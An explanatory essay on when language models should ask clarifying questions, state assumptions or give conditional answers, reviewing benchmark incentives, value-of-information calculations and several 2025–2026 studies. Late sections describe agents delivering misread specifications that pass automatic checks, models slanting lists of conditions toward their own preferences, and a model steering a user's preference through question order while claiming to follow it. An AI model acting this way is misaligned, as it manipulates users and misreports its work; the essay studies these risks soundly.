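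The incentive is similar when the request leaves something out. If 60 of every 100 people who send a question mean one thing and 40 mean another, a model that always assumes the first meaning can expect 60 points under ordinary marking. A model that asks gets none, because nobody is there to reply. Even if declining earned half a point, guessing would still score higher, by 60 points to 50. Asking each person one clarifying question might let the model give nearly all 100 what they wanted, but a benchmark can measure that only if a person or simulated user answers.

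On a question like the scholarship, where nobody has fixed a criterion, ordinary marking would reward a model for sharing the test author's.

### One default for many users

Preference training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Suppose a model names Bengaluru in half of its replies to the city question, and 60% of raters prefer Bengaluru to the other cities. By the formula above, with β = 0.1, training would raise Bengaluru's share of replies to about 98%, even though 40% of raters preferred another city.

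Experimental results are consistent with this. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) studied instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found that current techniques lead to "mode collapse on queries with many valid answers", meaning that the model keeps giving the same few answers. They also make the model harder to adapt to a particular person's judgements and make the spread of its answers less like the spread among people. Models trained only to predict text did better on these measures but were less useful because they followed instructions poorly.

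Sorensen then trained models on more than 40 datasets that call for varied answers, a method he calls Spectrum Tuning. The models followed instructions better and avoided the collapse. The narrowing therefore results from how developers currently tune models, and they can make models useful without it. His finding concerns instruction tuning as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing comes from raters' comparisons.

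A narrow default matters more when many decisions depend on it. Suppose a student applies to five scholarship funds, and each has a 30% chance of using a criterion that favours her. If the funds choose their criteria independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 17% (0.7⁵). If all five use the same model with the same default, the chance is 70%. She wins 1.5 awards on average in both cases, but with the shared model she wins either all five or none.

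More varied answers would spread this risk, but users still wouldn't know how the model had chosen. A model that named cities in proportion to people's preferences would in effect assign each user a criterion at random. Narrowing the range of answers does make the gap harder to detect, though, because a user who repeats her question keeps getting the same answer.

### What developers tell their models to do

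The two companies have published documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has changed the wording on asking in its document, the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By 2025 this had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The newer wording lets a model answer at once and still tell the user what it assumed.

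The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also discusses the risk that an assistant misunderstands a task, for example by deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent", and ask questions "as appropriate". This is a useful test for an agent because moving the files into one folder does little harm if the user meant something else, but deleting them might destroy her work.

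"As appropriate" leaves open how much doubt justifies a question. In OpenAI's summary of the Model Spec, admitting uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did the work at OpenAI, call this ranking "vague" in their 2026 article. A model could follow it by asking whenever it has a 5% doubt, or by asking only when it is more likely wrong than right. To set the threshold, a developer has to decide how many needless questions are worth one avoided mistake.

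OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. The chain of command settles the scholarship question only if the clerk or her committee has stated a criterion.

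Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, published 21 January 2026) sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic says it wants the model to understand the reasons for them, so that it can apply broad principles to situations nobody foresaw. The company accepts that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some for high-stakes behaviour, but warns that a model may apply rules badly if it follows them too rigidly.

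That trade-off applies to clarifying questions. A rule such as "ask whenever a request has two readings" would be easy to check, but a model that followed it would ask users needless questions, such as how long a birthday poem should be. A model that uses judgement can skip that question, but if it then chooses merit over need without telling the user, an outsider can't easily tell whether it broke its developer's guidance or applied it reasonably.

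These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but only indirect evidence of what their models do. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. To measure the effect of a passage on clarification, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it. If training also rewards the reply that looks most complete, that reward could work against the passage. The low rates of asking in current models are consistent with such a conflict, but they could also reflect a deliberate decision to interrupt users as little as possible.

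### When answering is the better choice

Whether asking a clarifying question saves users time depends on how often the model's default is wrong. Suppose a question takes each user one minute, while a wrong answer takes her ten minutes to notice and correct. If the default suits 80 of every 100 users, asking takes them 100 minutes in total and answering without asking takes 200. If it suits 95, asking still takes 100 minutes, but answering without asking takes only 50. On these figures, asking saves time when the default is wrong for more than 10% of users.

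Raters who mark down clarifying questions may therefore be responding to a real inconvenience. Someone who wanted a quick suggestion for dinner may be right to prefer a decent recipe to a question about her budget. Zhang and colleagues' method considers the extra turn only to break ties, so it favors a question over a direct answer if the question helps one more user in five, even if the other four gain nothing from replying.

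The figure of ten minutes is realistic only if the user notices the mistake and can undo it, and the clerk may not notice. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about the harm errors do in general. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. The break-even point therefore varies between requests, so no single rate of asking can suit them all.

Both stopping to ask and guessing can do more harm in long autonomous tasks. If a user starts a job in the evening and the agent stops after five minutes to ask a question, a night's work is lost. But if the agent has to fill 20 gaps and each guess has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36% (0.95²⁰), assuming the guesses are independent. The agent can, however, act on some gaps and save others for the user. An agent told to clean up a desktop could sort the files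 overnight and ask in the morning what to delete.

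## Ways to make the choice explicit

An agent that sorts the files overnight and saves its question about deletion for the morning has handled one request in two ways. Venugopal proposes a policy for deciding which response to use when:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Only one answer fits the premises | Answer directly |
| Several answers fit, and the user has supplied no criterion | Ask |
| Several answers fit, and several criteria are plausible | Give conditional answers |
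| Several answers fit, and usefulness requires a decision | Recommend one, with stated assumptions |

The last three conditions overlap. In the scholarship question, the clerk has given no criterion, merit and need are both plausible, and the fund has to pay somebody. Under the policy, the model should therefore ask, answer conditionally and recommend a student. Applying only the first match in the table doesn't solve the problem, because the model would then ask a question almost every time, even when the user just wants a prime number below 10.

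Choosing among the responses requires measuring how much each one helps. Venugopal names four parts of usefulness (relevance, informativeness, actionability and decisiveness) but does not say how to combine them, which would require another set of weights.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory offers a measure called the value of information, the expected improvement in the answer from learning a missing fact. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question in essentially this way:

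value = average over possible replies of (best expected result after the reply) − best expected result without asking

The model should ask if this value exceeds the cost of the question and no other response does better.

Suppose a user wants a summary of a report but doesn't say whether it is for executives or engineers, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to executives. The right version is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. Having to answer a question subtracts 0.1, and reading two versions to find the right one subtracts 0.15. The expected value is then 0.7 for writing only the executive version, 0.85 for writing both, and 0.9 for asking. The user's answer would raise the expected value from 0.7 to 1, so the question is worth 0.3 before subtracting the effort of answering it.

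If the user mentioned a board meeting earlier, the model's guess might have a 95% chance of being right. Answering at once is then worth 0.95 and asking is still worth 0.9, so the model should answer. With these values, asking is better only if the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%.

A serious mistake lowers that threshold. Suppose the model emails the summary directly to its recipients, and the wrong version would show confidential figures to people who shouldn't see them. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, the model should ask even when it is 95% sure.

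| Response | 70% sure | 95% sure | 95% sure, mistake worth −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the likelier version | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.75 |
| Write both and let the user pick | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ask first | **0.90** | 0.90 | **0.90** |

If a correct answer is worth 1, a mistake is worth −L, and asking reduces the payoff by c, then asking is better than guessing when the chance of a mistake exceeds c/(1 + L). With c = 0.1, this threshold is 2% when L = 4 and 0.1% when L = 99. Few guesses about a user's wishes are reliable enough to meet the lower threshold, so an agent should nearly always check before taking an irreversible action.

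Easy corrections have the opposite effect. Suppose the user sees the summary before it is sent to anyone, and having to get the other version reduces the value by 0.2. If she always notices a wrong version, answering at 70% certainty is worth 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, which is better than asking. A label such as "written for executives" makes her more likely to notice. Writing both versions is best if asking reduces the value by more than 0.15 and corrections are difficult, as when the user is asleep and needs the summary at breakfast.

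These comparisons suggest a policy with fewer overlaps:

| Response | When it does best |
|---|---|
| Answer without comment | Any plausible way of filling the gap would suit the user, or the model is almost sure |
| State an assumption | The guess is probably right, and the user can see and cheaply fix a mistake |
| Ask | The guess is doubtful or a mistake is expensive, and the user knows the answer |
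| Answer conditionally | There are only a few readings, and the user is unavailable or hasn't decided |
| Decline, or wait | A mistake would be severe, and nobody available can fill the gap |

Someone still has to supply the policy's numbers. The 0.7 is a prior, and the 0.1 is a judgement about the user's time. Asking the clerk also helps little if her committee has never set a rule, because she has no answer to give.

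### Estimating the value before asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method for deciding during a conversation whether to ask a question or answer at once, without any training. A language model first lists several guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts several questions, simulates the user's reply under different guesses, and estimates how good its answer would be after each reply. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected result is better than answering at once, after subtracting penalties that users can set.

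Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty, which can differ from the most valuable one. In the summary example, the model might be unsure whether the executives work in London or Paris. The answer would remove that uncertainty but would not change the summary.

The first test used ambiguous search questions, each with a list of possible meanings. A simulated user knew the intended meaning, and another model graded the final answer. With GPT-5.4 mini, two methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers about as correct as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. Every search question in the set was ambiguous, so the test can't measure how often REVOIR would ask a needless question about a clear request.

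In the second test, an agent cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the percentage of those preferences the meal satisfied. REVOIR scored 49.5% for users whose profiles it had not seen. An agent that always asked scored about the same but asked eleven times as many questions. REVOIR scored 56% when its prompt included example profiles of other users. A model that earlier researchers had trained specially for the task scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

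Some of these gains must come from REVOIR making better use of the replies, not just from asking well, because the agent that always asked had far more chances to learn the preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that tracking separate parts of a user's preferences, instead of making one overall guess, helped substantially.

When users could correct an answer, REVOIR with a small Llama model asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. Longer reasoning alone did not have this effect. GPT-5.4 mini rarely asked questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers did not consistently improve. *AbstentionBench* likewise found that training models to reason made them less likely to abstain.

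REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose main use is to show what to ask next. It also relies on the model's own guesses about what the request means. If the right reading is not among them, REVOIR does not count the value of asking about it.

### Rewarding useful questions

Other researchers train models to ask. CIGAsk, from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, adds two rewards to the usual reward for a correct final answer. The first, called counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped:

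gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A copy of the model that does not change during training computes both probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague question that gets the user to repeat herself has a gain near zero.

The second reward concerns when to ask for clarification. If the dataset marks a question as ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering at once.

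One test question, about a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019, was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" A model with instructions but no training asked, "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information from the reply and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the correct figure for 2019.

The table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of 1,952 questions about financial tables, for the same model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Accuracy is scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer.

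| Version | Accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows questions | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer and bonus for when to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

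The third row supports the suspicion that ordinary rewards do little to encourage models to ask questions, even when asking would improve the final answer. But the model was trained with a simulated user that had been given the exact meaning of each request.

The full version still asks too often for most uses. About 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so six in ten of its questions would be needless. Adding the gain reward raised the share of clear questions it asked about from 17% to 26%. This may be partly because the reward also applies to replies about clear questions and can reach 0.6, twice the penalty for asking (although the method rescales both before using them). On two sets of general-knowledge questions outside its training data, the model asked about only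 6% and 9%.

Li and colleagues ran each version of the training once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their comparisons with other groups' methods are even less reliable, because those methods used different base models and test procedures. Training also requires someone to label each question as ambiguous or not.

### When people answer the questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to question users and then write prompts for an image generator, and they tested it with real people. For training, they took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user who had the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final prompt.

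With one question allowed per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. Without any questions, the figures were 13.6% and 14.8%, so training improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking, and when it could choose, it asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training with impatient simulated users, who stopped answering at unpredictable points, did not help it deal with impatient users later.

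The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as she liked, up to 15. She did not see the result until the round ended.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words of dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
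| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain compares the picture made from the final prompt with one made from the participant's first request. It nearly doubled after training but stayed small on a scale where identical pictures score 1. It doesn't measure whether participants liked the result more. Participants read longer questions and wrote longer answers but finished sooner, perhaps because they felt they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions tired them.

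The study compared two versions of one assistant, but it did not test whether participants would have done as well by spending the same time on a more detailed first request. Participants also had a target in front of them, so they could check details such as whether the chairs were red. A person who wants a picture for her kitchen but has no particular picture in mind can't do this.

### Listing the readings with an answer to each

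A model can avoid the extra turn of a clarifying question by answering several readings of a request at once. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to do this. One of their examples is the film database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model writes two database queries and labels each with its reading. A user can spot the one she meant without writing a reply, and a program can run both.

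The training rewards recall on ambiguous requests and precision on clear ones. Recall is the share of the valid answers that the model lists, and precision is the share of the listed answers that are right. If an ambiguous request has three valid answers and the model lists two of them plus a wrong one, the reward is 2/3, and the wrong answer doesn't lower it. If the model lists the right answer to a clear request along with two unnecessary ones, the reward is only 1/3.

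The table compares the trained model with the same model before training, when it had only instructions to list readings. Abg-CoQA contains questions about short passages, and the other two datasets contain database requests. The model did not train on AmbiQT.

| Test set | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Ambiguous: found every valid answer | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| | Clear: share of listed answers that were right | 40.6% | 40.7% |
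| Ambrosia | Ambiguous: found every valid answer | 3.8% | 74.1% |
| | Clear: share of listed answers that were right | 18.8% | 74.7% |
| AmbiQT | Ambiguous: found every valid answer | 9.3% | 49.1% |

On all three sets, the trained model found every valid answer more often than an untrained model nearly 60 times its size. People who checked a sample judged that about nine in ten of the stated interpretations matched their answers.

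The second row shows over-asking by a model that lists interpretations. A clear question has one right answer, so a precision of 40.7% means the model usually listed at least one extra answer. The precision reward did not reduce these extra answers on Abg-CoQA. One likely reason is that Saparina and Lapata showed the model three ambiguous examples for every clear one, although clear questions are far more common in the dataset. Another is that scoring by word overlap gives partial credit for a wrong answer that resembles the right one, while a database query either returns the right result or doesn't.

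Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving extra readings is better than silently guessing wrong. That is reasonable for a query that might delete records, but for an ordinary question, each extra answer takes the user time to read. They capped the list at five readings and suggest that asking a question may work better when there are more. By the figures in the summary example, listing two versions was already slightly worse than asking.

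### Asking only about admitted assumptions

An agent might ask fewer needless questions if it first wrote down its assumptions. Yang and Wang (2026) tested this on engineering briefs in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*. Topology optimisation uses a computer to work out where to place material inside a block, for example to make a bracket stiff but light. The brief has to specify where the part is held, where the load acts and which regions must stay solid or empty. An agent that misreads the brief can still produce a finished design. For example, it might add a sensible-looking solid pad that nobody requested, which changes how much material the part may use.

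Of the 50 briefs, 40 were complete, seven lacked a fact and three described something no design could satisfy. The main agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the right specification or correctly refused in 37 cases when it worked from text alone. When it had tools for building and checking the geometry, but was told to assume anything missing, it was right in 44. The tools also increased the number of wrong specifications that it delivered as finished. These passed all the automatic checks, which test whether a problem can be solved but not whether it is the one the engineer meant.

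Allowing the agent to ask questions corrected all six remaining errors, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. In a further trial, the agent had to record where each value came from and could ask only about values it had tagged as assumed. This eliminated the 45 needless questions, but the agent got three fewer outcomes right. With only 50 briefs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

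On these figures, free questioning is better if one wrong specification does more harm than 15 needless questions. This is plausible for a bracket that someone will manufacture, but less so for a first sketch.

An agent can disclose an assumption only if it recognises that it is making one, and the lost outcomes fit this general weakness. Yang and Wang report that neither the agent's free-text notes nor its source tags reliably distinguished wrong readings from right ones. A "from the brief" tag may even reassure an engineer about a value that the agent misread.

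The agent's perfect score when it asked questions also depended on unusually good replies. The agent had to offer two to four readings. If none was right, a script supplied the missing facts from the reference answer, so even a badly chosen question could succeed. The two researchers settled the contested cases themselves and initially disagreed about 8 of 41.

### What a stated assumption should contain

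Stating an assumption helps the user most if the model also says what would change the answer. If the model writes "I ranked the students by grades, so A", the user learns the criterion. Adding "By need it would be B" shows the user that the criterion decided the result. Wen and colleagues found larger losses in reports with stated assumptions, but the agents chose when to state them, so this finding is not evidence against the practice.

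For a weighted criterion, the model can give the tipping point at which the answer changes instead of applying its own weights. In the scholarship example, the committee then only has to decide whether severe need, compared with moderate need, is worth more than 0.8 grade points.

### Defaults that the user sets

A user can state standing preferences once instead of repeating them in every request. She might tell an assistant to assume that she is vegetarian, that rent matters more to her than climate, and that it may book anything refundable without asking. Such defaults reduce the need for clarifying questions. They may also make the assistant's choices less susceptible to irrelevant influences. Pranav M R and colleagues cite an experiment in which models chose between products with the same ratings and prices. Nudges in how the options appeared strongly affected the models' choices, but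 explicit user profiles suppressed the effect.

A default can also go out of date or apply where it shouldn't. A clerk who saved "rank applicants by grades" for one fund may forget it when she moves to a hardship fund. The rule would then shape the ranking without her noticing, just as a criterion chosen by the model would have. An assistant should therefore mention any default that decides the answer, and a short note such as "I used your saved rule, grades first" would be enough.

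Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest giving users such control within each request. An image generator that receives "a woman in a kitchen" has to choose her age, race and clothing, and the style of the room. They propose showing these choices as settings, with an option to vary or randomise them. An outside tool should do the randomising, as with the coin flip in *Value Leakage*.

One proposal for questions asked in words is to show several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each and a note on where they differ. A switch could offer "give me your best guess" or "show me alternatives", and the user could ask for a stricter or more permissive interpretation. The switch resembles a cost setting in REVOIR because it lets the user choose how much to read for a better chance of the right answer.

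Institutions could also use disagreement among a model's verdicts as a warning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges a post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. The Mason City district could have asked whether each book mentions, describes or narrates a sex act. Books with three yeses would have been clear cases under the law, and staff would have seen from the others that they needed a threshold. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a case is clear, because a model can interpret every paraphrase the same way. A second proposal is to give the model decided cases, which someone still has to choose, and ask which of them a new case most resembles, roughly as a common-law judge would.

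Gur-Arieh and colleagues present these as design principles and have not tested them with users. A panel with four readings might prompt a hiring manager to think about what "qualified" means, or she might click on the first one without considering the question.

### A list of conditions is also a selection

An answer such as "If merit matters most, A; if need matters most, B" still depends on the model's selection of conditions, even though it looks neutral. The committee might care about who would be the first in their family to attend university, or might require a minimum grade and then go by need. A user who sees only the two listed conditions may not think of these alternatives.

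The choice of conditions can also favour one answer. Suppose a model lists grades, exam results, teachers' reports and financial need, and A leads on the first three. The clerk sees three reasons for A and one for B, but those three may all measure academic merit. A model might also select conditions to suit its own preference, as Claude models seemed to do with research papers in *Value Leakage*.

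Clarifying questions have the same problem. "Does the fund put grades or need first?" leaves out funds that draw lots among qualified applicants. The model can reduce the risk by adding "or something else?", grouping criteria that measure the same thing, and explaining why it included the criteria it lists. It can't list everything, and a list of 20 conditions would be as unhelpful to the clerk as answering "It depends".

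### Simulated users know what they want

Except for the study with 76 participants, the trials of clarifying questions described here used simulated users with a stored intent. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this probably makes the questions look more useful than they would be with people who misunderstand them, answer carelessly or don't know the answer.

In the summary example, asking was worth 0.9, assuming the reply always identifies the right version. If it does so only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.7, the same as guessing. The reply could be wrong if, for example, the user says "executives" because her manager asked for the summary, but the manager plans to give it to the engineers.

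Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulator with human judgement. People agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grades for answers in 41 of 57. REVOIR also remained effective when the simulated user was inattentive. These checks cover how a user reacts to answers once her intent is known, but not whether she has an intent.

Researchers also have to guess how patient simulated users should be. Pranav M R and colleagues modelled impatient users who answered about two-thirds of the questions on average, whatever the questions were like. The real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant, which no such model would predict. The researchers suggest making patience depend on how much the user still has to say in future simulators.

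### When the question forms the preference

A value-of-information calculation treats the user's reply as evidence of what they already wanted. That works for a date, a species or an omitted detail in a photograph, but it may fail when the user has never thought about the matter. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about how AI systems could learn human preferences, gives the example of a survey in which people's answers reverse when the order of the questions changes.

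The same could happen to the scholarship committee. If a model first asked whether a scholarship should reward years of hard work, and then asked which student should get it, the committee might answer "A". If the model instead began by asking whether a talented student should have to leave university for lack of money, the committee might answer "B". Either answer would look like a clear instruction, and the model could truthfully say it had followed the committee's stated criterion, even though its choice of first question had decided the winner.

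This creates a problem for any system that learns from how well its final answer matches the user's stated wishes. The system can improve its score by finding out what she wants or by steering her towards something easy to provide. The trials with stored intents can't reveal such steering, because the simulated user's goal stays the same whatever the model asks. Pranav M R and colleagues list uncertain and evolving preferences among the cases their study does not cover.

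It can be reasonable for a user to form a preference during a conversation. Someone who has never weighed rent against climate may get more help from a good question than from a recommendation. The law school applicants who worked out what "best" meant by visiting campuses were also influenced by what they saw. But they could compare several campuses, while a user who answers one question, presented in one order, sees only the considerations the model raised.

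When the stakes justify the time, a model could raise the opposing considerations together, or ask about them again later in a different order. If the replies conflict, it could tell the committee, "You chose A when I asked about effort first, and B when I asked about hardship first." The members would then know they have not yet agreed on a rule. The model should not average the conflicting replies or keep only the latest.
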